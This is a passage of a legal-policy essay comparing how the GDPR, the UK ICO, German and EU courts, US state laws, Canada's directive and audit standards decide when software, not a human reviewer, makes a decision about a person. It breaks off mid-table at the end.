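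Whether a person is meaningfully involved also depends on when they act. In the ICO's example of a bank whose system decides immediately on higher credit limits, a human who reviews only challenged cases is involved too late, because theGDPR-relevant decision has already been made. Someone who only enters the data is not meaningfully involved either, because they act before the decision. The ICO's earlier guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, tells organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the individual, and then to ask when the human was involved relative to that step.

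The draft's last criterion covers only the data on which the decision was based, whereas the Working Party wanted reviewers to consider all the relevant data. An officer who compares the score with the out-of-date tax record meets the draft's criterion but still misses the lost job. The ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive, so it could require more in a particular case, but the final guidance would protect people better if it explicitly called for all the relevant data to be considered.

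Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK. An organisation can usually still make automated decisions if it provides the four safeguards, though it may not use "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, as its legal basis. The police and other law enforcement bodies have their own version of the test in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which uses the same definition of solely automated but covers only adverse effects. They may also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

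### When the system only applies a rule

Human involvement matters only if there is a decision, and the ICO's draft excludes a broad group of systems at this first step. Under the draft, a system that applies a simple human-set rule without evaluating anyone makes no decision, as with the payment cards.

Recital 71 of the GDPR gives this view some support, since it refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. But some German commentators reject the idea that a fixed rule keeps a case outside Article 22, and the article's wording gives them a good argument. The 1995 directive covered only processing intended to evaluate a person. Article 22 drops that limit and refers to automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that other kinds of processing count too.

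The Article 29 Working Party gave an example that fits the broader view. It said that imposing speeding fines purely on evidence from speed cameras is automated decision-making, though not necessarily profiling. The decision would be based on profiling if the amount of the fine depended on an assessment of the driver's habits over time. A camera that issues a fine to everyone above the limit is applying a rule that humans set, so it is hard to see why the fine would be the system's decision under the ICO's approach.

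Much of public administration applies fixed rules, as the speed camera does, rather than a learned risk score. Biber takes several examples from reports by EU institutions. One unemployment benefits system checks whether an applicant meets all the conditions, then calculates the amount and duration of payments from her average salary. In Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality, rule-based software has handled applications for home care, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits. If systems like these make no decisions, the authorities that use them do not need a meaningful reviewer and do not have to provide the safeguards.

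The applicant with the old salary would then be worse off with a simpler program. Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with a rule that refuses everyone whose recorded income exceeds a fixed limit. A human wrote the rule, and it may be lawful, but the software wrongly applies it to a salary she no longer earns. She needs a person to look at her case as much as before, yet she might lose the right to one. Robodebt also ran on a fixed formula, and the harm came from applying it to people it did not fit.

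The ICO's draft refers to "a simple rule" but doesn't specify how simple the rule must be. The ICO could narrow the exclusion by limiting it to rules that can be applied without facts about an individual's circumstances. The card example would still be excluded, but income limits would be covered.

### California's three elements and the EU's AI Act

California reached a similar definition by narrowing a broader draft. The state's privacy agency finalised its regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in September 2025, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The final text covers technology only if it replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means the business uses the output to make a decision without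 human involvement.

Under the regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This list is shorter than the ICO's but stricter about data, because a reviewer who looks only at what the system used has not done enough if other relevant information exists. Tying her authority to her analysis also helps, because the power to refuse or pay means little if her employer expects her to follow the score.

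If there is too little human involvement, consumers generally get notice before the business uses the technology, access to information about how it worked, and a right to opt out. In many cases a business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. California thus accepts later human review as a remedy, but the original decision still counts as automated. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

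*When is a decision automated*, a legal taxonomy of automated decisions, contrasts the GDPR, where protection depends on the concept of "solely automated" decisions, with the EU's AI Act, where it depends on whether a system is "high-risk". Meaningful human review takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but a high-risk system under the AI Act remains high-risk even with the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

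Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

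The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight mostly concern what reviewers are able to do. A benefits office could use a model with clear explanations and a prominent override button, and train its staff, but its officers might still confirm every recommendation without reading it. That would raise questions under Article 26 of the Act, and the refusals could still count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Complying with one law is therefore poor evidence of how the other applies.

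Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Separate verification matters because a second person's agreement may add little. Uber also required two employees to agree, and the Court of Appeal was not persuaded that either of them had contributed much.

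### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The EU has been negotiating the text of the rule. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. The existing exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent would have stayed, but the contract exception would have become broader. A lender could have called an automated decision necessary for a loan agreement even if an employee could have made it.

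The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began to rework the proposal early in 2026, and its presidency circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. In March, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, analysed a draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's companion article, *The Digital Omnibus*, also described the proposal to weaken Article 22 as "no longer present".

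The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had also sought to change. EDRi described a draft from seven months earlier, so its findings do not establish how the October position treats Article 22. The Council must still agree a final text with the European Parliament, and those negotiations could restore the Commission's wording. The current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

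The outcome matters less for the boundary between deciding and advising than the campaign over it might suggest. The Commission wanted to make it easier to take solely automated decisions, but it kept the word "solely" and did not define it. Under either text, an organisation with a weak reviewer would be unsure whether its decisions count as solely automated, although under the Commission's text it would risk less if they did.

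### Judged after the fact

That uncertainty is the main objection to the involvement test. An organisation has to know on the day it sends a refusal whether it is making an automated decision, because the answer determines what it must tell the applicant and, in the EU, whether it may send the refusal. But a court or regulator decides only later, from whatever evidence has survived, whether a person's involvement was meaningful. In 2021 a court accepted Uber's argument that its two-person review was meaningful, but in 2023 another court rejected the same argument for three drivers.

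Critics can also argue that the test rewards the wrong effort, because a prudent employer will produce whatever evidence a regulator can see. The employer might add a box where the reviewer confirms that she has considered all relevant data, a minimum wait before the "confirm" button works, and a stock paragraph of reasons. All of these are as easy to produce without a real review as with one. The ICO's advice to keep a record of how the human was involved is sensible, but following it may add paperwork without changing the decision.

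On the first point, the regulators can reasonably reply that much of the test can be applied in advance. An employer knows whether its reviewers can change a recommendation, have had any training, see the case before the letter goes out, and see every case or one in ten. The Working Party wants organisations to settle these matters in the impact assessment, and recommends this particularly to those unsure whether Article 22 applies to them. An organisation still in doubt can treat the decision as automated. In the UK this is not very burdensome, since it mostly means providing the safeguards. In the EU the organisation must also find an exception that fits, which may be impossible for a private company without a contract or explicit consent.

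A precise threshold, such as a minimum time per file, would also be easy to game. British ministers can still draw such lines under Article 22D, also in Chapter III, by making regulations that declare whether there is meaningful human involvement in certain cases. They could use this power to rule out batch approval, or to declare that a caseworker's confirmation is always enough. The second rule would give organisations the certainty they want, but it would return to the authority view and protect applicants no better than if the caseworker's actual role were ignored.

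The reply is weaker against compliance that exists only on paper. Checks made in advance reveal a reviewer who lacks authority or is brought in too late, but not one who has the authority, training and time to review a case and clicks "confirm" without doing so. The Working Party forbids fabricated involvement, and the ICO requires the reviewer to apply its criteria in every case, but neither says what evidence would show that the reviewer had done so. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted an interview as evidence, which was reasonable for a handful of drivers accused of fraud but would be hard to repeat for 200 refused housing claims a month. An office with that many cases would need another way to show that its officers' reviews could have changed the result.

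## The system decides when its output drives the outcome

If an officer refuses all 200 applicants with scores of 70 or above, how the officer handled each file may not matter much. A regulator applying an influence test must establish what effect the scores had. This is sometimes easier than reconstructing what an officer thought, but a perfect match between scores and refusals is not enough to establish that effect.

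The EU's highest court adopted a version of this test in a credit-report case where one company calculated a customer's score and another turned the customer down.

### The credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells businesses estimates of how likely a person is to meet payment commitments. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only gave information to its business partners and that they made the decisions.

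Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the judges took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced this result automatically. To assess the effect on OQ, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks "draw strongly" on the score and that an insufficient score leads to refusal of a consumer loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

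The judges treated the score as a separate decision that came before the bank's refusal and was solely automated because software had calculated it. They did not find that the refusal itself was solely automated, and they did not examine what any bank employee had done. The bank's reliance on the score showed that the earlier decision had a significant effect on OQ. Employing conscientious loan officers would therefore not change SCHUFA's legal position if those officers still drew strongly on the score.

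The judges read the article this way mainly because a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges also saw a risk that businesses would get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

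The ruling depends heavily on how the Wiesbaden court described the banks' behaviour. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, noted this reliance and thought it less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision at all than that the other conditions were met. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, observed within two weeks of the judgment that it did not settle when a score stops having a decisive influence or how anyone could prove this in practice.

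A credit agency usually has no contract with the person it scores, so it cannot use the contract exception to Article 22's ban. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority dealt with a case about an online application to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later using a risk score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection.

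It held that both companies had made automated decisions. The supplier, which turned the customer away, could rely on the exception for decisions necessary to enter into a contract, so it received only a reprimand for telling the customer too little. KSV1870, which supplied the score, had no lawful ground for automating its decision because it had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. It may no longer use the customer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the customer agrees. A supplier that calculated its own scores might avoid this problem, though it would probably know less about its applicants.

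### Who has to prove the influence

OQ could rely on a court finding about how banks use scores, but most people who are refused a loan or a phone contract know only that a company turned them down. German courts disagreed about how much more they had to show. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court presumed that a company that pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone proves otherwise. Two months later, in OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the appeal court held that a possibility of influence was not enough. The appeal court had a point, since a test of influence should require more than proof that a score was available, but its approach asked customers for evidence that only the bank was likely to have.

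On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled more in line with the Bayreuth court. A man had received a letter from SCHUFA listing every score it had sent to companies about him in the previous twelve months. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% on enquiries from the same bank, and that the letter did not explain why.

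Under the ruling, such a person has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected to it, made an adverse decision about a contract at around that time. The court then presumes that the decision rested largely on the score, unless the agency rebuts this. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a commentary for the news site netzpolitik.org, the lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this a "lightning and thunder" rule, with the score as the lightning and the refusal as the thunder that follows.

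The presumption that a score drove the decision will sometimes be wrong, because a bank may request a score before almost every loan decision, including those it makes for other reasons. An applicant rejected because their income is plainly too low will also have a recent score on file. The presumption is still fairer than making applicants prove that the score drove the decision, because an agency can ask its business customers how they used a score, whereas a rejected applicant has little hope of finding out.

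SCHUFA's side also pointed to the law requiring banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The court was not persuaded because, as Pfitzer summarises it, such a duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. This reasoning contradicts the authority view, under which the bank's legal responsibility would have settled who made the decision.

SCHUFA formally won, because the court set aside the judgments against it and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. The Dresden appeal court had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed the man. The Federal Court disagreed, because a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies on it to make, carry out or end a contract. This may exclude his "base score" of 20.22%, which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and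 never sends to anyone else.

Hubrig objects that people can now find out how the scoring works only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She thinks this turns a right to control one's data into a means of limiting damage. Her criticism is fair, but the problem comes from the influence test as much as from the ruling, because a score that nobody has used has not yet influenced anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, likewise treats profiling as a decision if its result decisively guides what the third party does. To protect people before a third party acts on a score, a law would have to attach the right to an explanation to scoring itself.

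The German rulings concern an old scoring model that SCHUFA began to replace in the spring of 2026. A new national provision on scoring was also due to take effect on 20 November. Hubrig argues that the rulings will still matter because they interpret the GDPR, not just one company's formula.

### What the scorer must explain

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In one case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), this means Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

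Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this duty, because few people could make sense of it. The judges suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the benefits office might tell the applicant that her score would have been 30 instead of 74 without the recorded salary. She would then see that the office had used the income from her old job.

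The word "actually" also matters, because Dun & Bradstreet must explain the calculation it used. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the company has to account for any discrepancy between the result it gave the customer and the result of the real profiling. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

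The German court applied these standards to SCHUFA's letter and found it inadequate. The letter listed types of data with ratings from "++" down to "–". SCHUFA would also have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weighted the types of data against each other, and why its scores for the same person differed so widely. But Pfitzer notes that, on the court's reading, the GDPR does not entitle anyone to information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is. A customer can therefore learn how SCHUFA arrived at her score without learning how often such scores are wrong, even though knowing the error rate would help her decide whether to contest the score.

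Regulators can use fines to enforce the duty to explain. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications without human intervention. According to datenschutz notizen, the company gave boilerplate answers when customers asked for reasons.

### How much influence is enough

Under *SCHUFA*, a score counts as a decision only if it is close to decisive. Other rules apply at much lower levels of influence, though a few require about as much as *SCHUFA* does.

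Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has governed federal departments since 2019, has the lowest threshold. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The definition sets no minimum degree of influence, so a system that produces a score would be covered even if officers barely looked at it. Departments answer a questionnaire about the likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and about how easily those effects could be reversed. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the upper two a person must make the final decision and the department must give people fuller explanations.

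Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, for example on employment, lending, housing, health care or public benefits. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. It can do this by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

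If the outcome is bad for the consumer, the business must describe the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days. It must also tell the consumer how to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", offer a meaningful human review. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Colorado uses human review as a remedy, so a company that already has a person reviewing each case still has these duties if its software affects the result.

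The law replaced an earlier Colorado act that never took effect. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators dropped its duties to carry out impact assessments, maintain a risk management policy and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining duties are lighter, which makes a low threshold easier to defend. California's rules start on the same day but do not apply if a person is properly involved. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". A lender with careful reviewers could use the same model in both states and have duties only in Colorado.

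The exact threshold has been in dispute in Colorado for months. The attorney general may issue rules on what "materially influence" means. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that in August 2026 his office asked for comments on a "low" and a "high" version of the non-de minimis standard. A revised draft of 6 October includes a presumption of material influence. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules. Presumptions have become important in Colorado, as in Germany, because influence is hard to observe from outside.

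The EU's AI Act uses similar wording to exempt some systems from its high-risk rules. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for deviations from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work. The developer makes this judgment first and must document it. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the benefits office's model could not qualify for the exemption, however little the officers relied on it. The EU has deferred the duties for these listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

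Memorandum M-25-21, issued to US federal agencies by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must then test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. A system can still be high-impact if a person oversees each decision. Because the wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", a score could qualify alongside other important grounds. It probably would not qualify if it were one of ten minor considerations.

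New York City's Local Law 144 sets the highest threshold of these, for tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which the city's rules narrow to three situations: the employer relies solely on the tool's simplified output, such as a score or ranking; gives that output more weight than any other criterion; or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight falls outside the law. Employers covered by the law must have a recent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

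The same refusal can satisfy some of these phrases and not others. Suppose the benefits office replaces its threshold of 70 with a points sheet. An officer awards 0 to 20 points on each of four criteria, with more points for a weaker claim. The model adds 0 to 20 more, and the office refuses anyone with 60 or above. The applicant who lost her job gets 47 points from the officer and 15 from the model, a total of 62. With the correct salary, the model would have given her 4, for a total of 51, and the office would have paid her.

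The model's points changed the outcome, although they counted for no more than any one of the officer's four criteria. The table compares the thresholds as if each applied to a benefits office.

| Rule | Operative phrase | Would this score meet the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | "assists or replaces" human judgment | Yes |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | a "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Yes |
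| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "materially influencing" the outcome | Yes, and the model is high-risk anyway because it profiles people |
| M-25-21 | "a principal basis" | Arguable |
| *SCHUFA* | a "determining role" | Only if a bad score nearly always leads to refusal |
| Local Law 144 | sole factor, heaviest factor, or one that overrules others | No |

The weight on the sheet can also be misleading. Suppose cautious officers give nearly everyone between 45 and 50 points in total. Among these claimants, anyone who gets 15 or more from the model is refused, and anyone who gets fewer than 10 is paid. The model supplies only a fifth of the available points but decides most cases, because the officers' points hardly vary. A rule based on stated weights, such as New York's, would miss this. The approach in *SCHUFA* would be more likely to catch it, since the Court of Justice considered how often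 a bad score led to refusal.

### When a vendor's recommendation creates liability

A company that influences hiring decisions can also be liable for discrimination, even if it never hires or rejects anyone in its own name. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA said that its business partners made the decisions in its case.

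American employment discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin held in July 2024 that Workday could plausibly be an agent because employers had allegedly handed the traditional task of screening candidates to Workday's software. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying each employer's criteria. By this reasoning, a company that sells an employer a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if the employer used it to sort applicants, because the employer would still be doing the screening itself.

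In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. It covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its system had not recommended. In July she extended it to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024.

None of these rulings found that Workday's tools discriminated. Mobley must still show that the recommendations disadvantaged older applicants, and the case would be weaker if employers often ignored them. But the approach closes a gap much like the one in *SCHUFA*. The vendor could explain a ranking and detect bias across thousands of customers' vacancies, while an employer that sees only the ranked list may be unable to do either.

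In Europe, counting the score as a decision triggers a set of data protection duties, including a general prohibition. But in the American case, Workday's influence matters only because it may make the company liable for an unlawful result. A fair recommendation could be just as influential without creating any liability.

### A summary with no score

Without exclusions for some software, an influence test would require a notice for every email search and translated document. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 excludes from its definition of the technology any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. Separately, actions in which the technology summarises or organises information for a person do not count as important decisions, unless the system produces a score, ranking, recommendation, prediction or other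 inference that materially influences the outcome. The exclusion for tools has no such condition.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring model with a language model that summarises each file in three sentences. For the applicant who lost her job, it might write that the tax record shows a full-time salary, that she declares no income, and that the office refused one of her earlier claims. Or it might write that she declares no income since leaving her job in April, that the tax record covers an earlier period, and that the office approved her most recent claim. Both summaries could be accurate, and neither contains a score or recommendation. But an officer with a minute per file would probably suspect the applicant after reading the first and pay her after reading the second.

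Presentation alone can change expert judgments. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. More of them chose radiation when they saw the same statistics as chances of dying rather than chances of surviving. The experiment involved no AI and varied the wording of the figures, not which facts people saw, so it doesn't measure how strongly a summary would sway a benefits officer. But leaving out the lost job would probably matter at least as much as rewording a percentage.

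Whether Colorado's law covers the summary depends largely on the word "solely". On a strict reading, a tool that detects a mismatch between declared and recorded income does more than summarise, because it draws an inference about the applicant. On a looser reading, picking out the important facts is what summarising means. The first exclusion would then exempt the tool, and the condition about inferences in the second would never apply. The attorney general could prevent this with a rule that a tool is not "solely" summarising if it selects or characterises facts in a way that bears on eligibility.

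The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for preparatory tasks, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people. A summary that evaluates whether an applicant seems reliable would probably count as profiling, so the system would stay high-risk. A summary that only leaves things out is harder to catch under either law, because it doesn't explicitly evaluate anyone and the officer can't notice the omission unless she opens the file.

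### If useful advice always has influence

Critics can argue that influence tests have no natural limit, because any tool worth buying changes some decisions. A blood test determines the treatment of many patients, but we do not say that the laboratory decided to operate. An officer who reads a good summary, checks it against the file and changes her mind has been influenced, but she has still made the decision. A test based only on influence does not distinguish her from a colleague who approves whatever the summary suggests.

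An influence test may discourage accurate tools. Reviewers should rely more on an accurate score than on a poor one, so the accurate score is more likely to cross the threshold and trigger duties. A vendor has no duties under the test if reviewers ignore its model because it is inaccurate. If the threshold is low, businesses may also put a notice about automated technology on every form, and people may soon stop reading the notices.

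Defenders of influence tests can concede that influence does not show who made a decision, and still argue that safeguards should depend on what is at stake. The applicant with the old salary needs to know which data the office used and how to correct them, no matter how much the officer relied on the score or how carefully the officer considered it. The blood test example supports this argument, because governments regulate the accuracy of diagnostic tests even though a doctor decides on the treatment. Canada's directive likewise covers nearly all assistance and matches the duties to the possible harm.

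I find the Canadian version of this reply persuasive for explanations, corrections and testing, because they take relatively little effort and can help even when a person really did decide.

This argument is less persuasive for a general prohibition such as Article 22. A ban on judgment by machine makes little sense if a person made the judgment, so it matters whether the person or the system made it, and a high threshold like the one in *SCHUFA* is appropriate.

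The severity of a rule should therefore help determine how much influence a system must have before the rule applies. Canada and Colorado combine low thresholds with graded or fairly light duties, and the GDPR combines a high threshold with a prohibition. New York's law fits this pattern badly because it requires only an audit, a published summary and a notice from employers, but applies only when a tool outweighs or displaces everything else. A lower threshold would add little to employers' burden and cover many more of the tools that shape who gets an interview.

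Even under Canada's rules, it sometimes matters whether a person or the system made the decision. At the two highest impact levels, where a mistake could cause someone to lose their home or the right to stay in the country, a person must make the final decision, so a department using such a system needs to know whether its officer made that decision or only signed it.

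## Auditors ask whether the human review can be shown to work

Auditors treat a department officer's click on "confirm" as a control, meaning a step that an organisation relies on to prevent or catch errors. They want to know whether the control works, and they expect the organisation to have evidence that it does. They don't usually consider whether the officer made the decision or only signed it.

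This approach could give a demanding definition, in which a person decides only if the organisation can show that her review would probably have caught a wrong recommendation. Otherwise, the system decides. No auditing standard defines a decision this way, but auditors already apply a similar burden of proof. Under the US Government Accountability Office's financial audit manual (GAO, 2026), an auditor counts an item as a failure if she cannot test it, for instance because the organisation has lost the paperwork, and no other test will do.

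### Automated, manual and IT-dependent controls

Auditors often classify controls by how far they depend on software. An automated control runs without a person, as when a payment system blocks a second claim under the same national insurance number. A manual control needs no computer, as when an officer compares a paper payslip with the income on a form. In what Finney's *What Are Internal Controls* (2022) calls an IT-dependent manual control, a person does the checking but relies on something a computer produced. Thomson Reuters' *Understand controls and evaluate design*, a help page for audit software, gives manual reviews of computer-generated reports as an example of an IT-dependent control. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a manual for auditing federal information systems, has an equivalent category, a "user control" whose effectiveness depends on the system's processing.

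The approval by the officer in the benefits office is IT-dependent, because she reads a score, a recommendation and a tax record on a screen. An office might still describe such an approval as a manual control. *Auditing Standard No. 12*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, lists approvals and reviews among the controls in a manual system.

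Such a control can fail because the officer does not look at the file, or because she relies on wrong information, such as the out-of-date tax record, which careful reading does not correct. An auditor therefore has to test the data and the software as well as the officer. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the Dutch probation service for using faulty algorithms to assess the risk that prisoners would reoffend, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

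Auditors also tend to trust people less than data protection lawyers do. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a listed company's internal control over financial reporting, an automated control generally carries less risk than one that depends on an individual, if the company's wider IT controls are effective. This is because software applies the same check to every file, but it also repeats any mistake in that check, as Robodebt did.

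### What lies behind a signature

The closest thing in financial auditing to reviewing an AI system's output is a management review control, in which a manager checks a report for signs of error. The PCAOB published Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 in October 2013, after its inspectors had found many shortcomings in audits of internal control. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns of Deficiencies in Internal Control Audits* lists the alert's subjects, which include testing management review controls and system-generated data and reports. The alert explains how to apply a standard that the PCAOB later renumbered as AS 2201. Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 do not change the tests of controls.

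Suppose a finance manager reviews her company's monthly payroll. The company has 400 employees who earn $5,000 a month on average, so she expects a total of $2 million. Her instructions are to investigate any difference of more than $50,000. This month's report shows $2.09 million. She asks the payroll team about the extra $90,000 and learns that the company is still paying 18 people who have left. She has the payments stopped and signs the report.

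An auditor would first ask what total the manager expected before she opened the report, because without a figure in mind she might have found almost any total reasonable. The auditor would also ask whether her threshold is low enough, since with a limit of $50,000 the company could pay ten former employees every month without anyone investigating. For the month with the $90,000 gap, the auditor would want to see how she resolved it, perhaps from her emails to the payroll team and the corrected list of employees, and would not accept a note saying only "difference explained".

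The auditor would then check where the manager got the figure of 400 employees. If it came from the personnel department, it is independent of the payroll. If she had taken the number from the payroll system, it would have been 418. She would then have expected a total of $2.09 million, which matched the payroll, and signed without finding the error, even though she had followed the procedure exactly.

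The manager's signature would look the same in either case, and even if she had never opened the report. The alert therefore warns auditors that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review is effective.

In the benefits office, an officer could form an expectation by reading the application before she sees the score. She would then investigate the gap between the application, which declares no income, and the applicant's tax record, which shows a salary. She might resolve it by asking for a recent payslip and saving a copy. She would also need to know the date of the tax record to judge whether it is reliable. An officer who only clicks "confirm" leaves no record of these checks.

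A supervisor's review would not fill the gap. If the officers' supervisor sees 200 refusals on a monthly chart, against 195 the month before, she has no reason to suspect that one of them is wrong. Auditors would say her review lacks precision. AS 2201 says that a high-level review may help to identify breakdowns in lower-level controls without being precise enough to catch individual errors.

Financial auditors have found these reviews hard to test, even with a detailed standard and a regulator inspecting their work. Compliance Week's *All Management Review Controls articles* notes that the PCAOB saw some improvement in its 2018 inspections but kept management review controls as an area of focus in 2019. The Center for Audit Quality's *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020) drew on separate interviews with company accountants and their external auditors about the difficulties.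 Organisations that use AI in decisions about people rarely face such inspections, so their evidence about human review is probably weaker.

### A well-designed review that nobody carries out

AS 2201 separates the design of a control from its operating effectiveness. To test the design, an auditor asks whether the control would prevent or detect significant errors if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person carrying it out has that authority and competence. GAO adds a step between the two, in which auditors establish that the control exists and that the organisation has put it into use. GAO auditors also consider whether staff applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently they did so, and who applied it.

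A procedure that gives the officer one minute per file and no way to request a payslip fails on design, because even a diligent officer could not find the lost job. There is little point in testing whether she follows it. If the office gives her fifteen minutes, access to recent payslips and the power to change the outcome, the design may be good. The procedure may still fail in operation because the officer is tired or has learned that the score is usually right.

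Auditors can test whether the human review works in four main ways, which AS 2201 ranks by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and shows how each might work in the benefits office.

| Test | What the auditor would do | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
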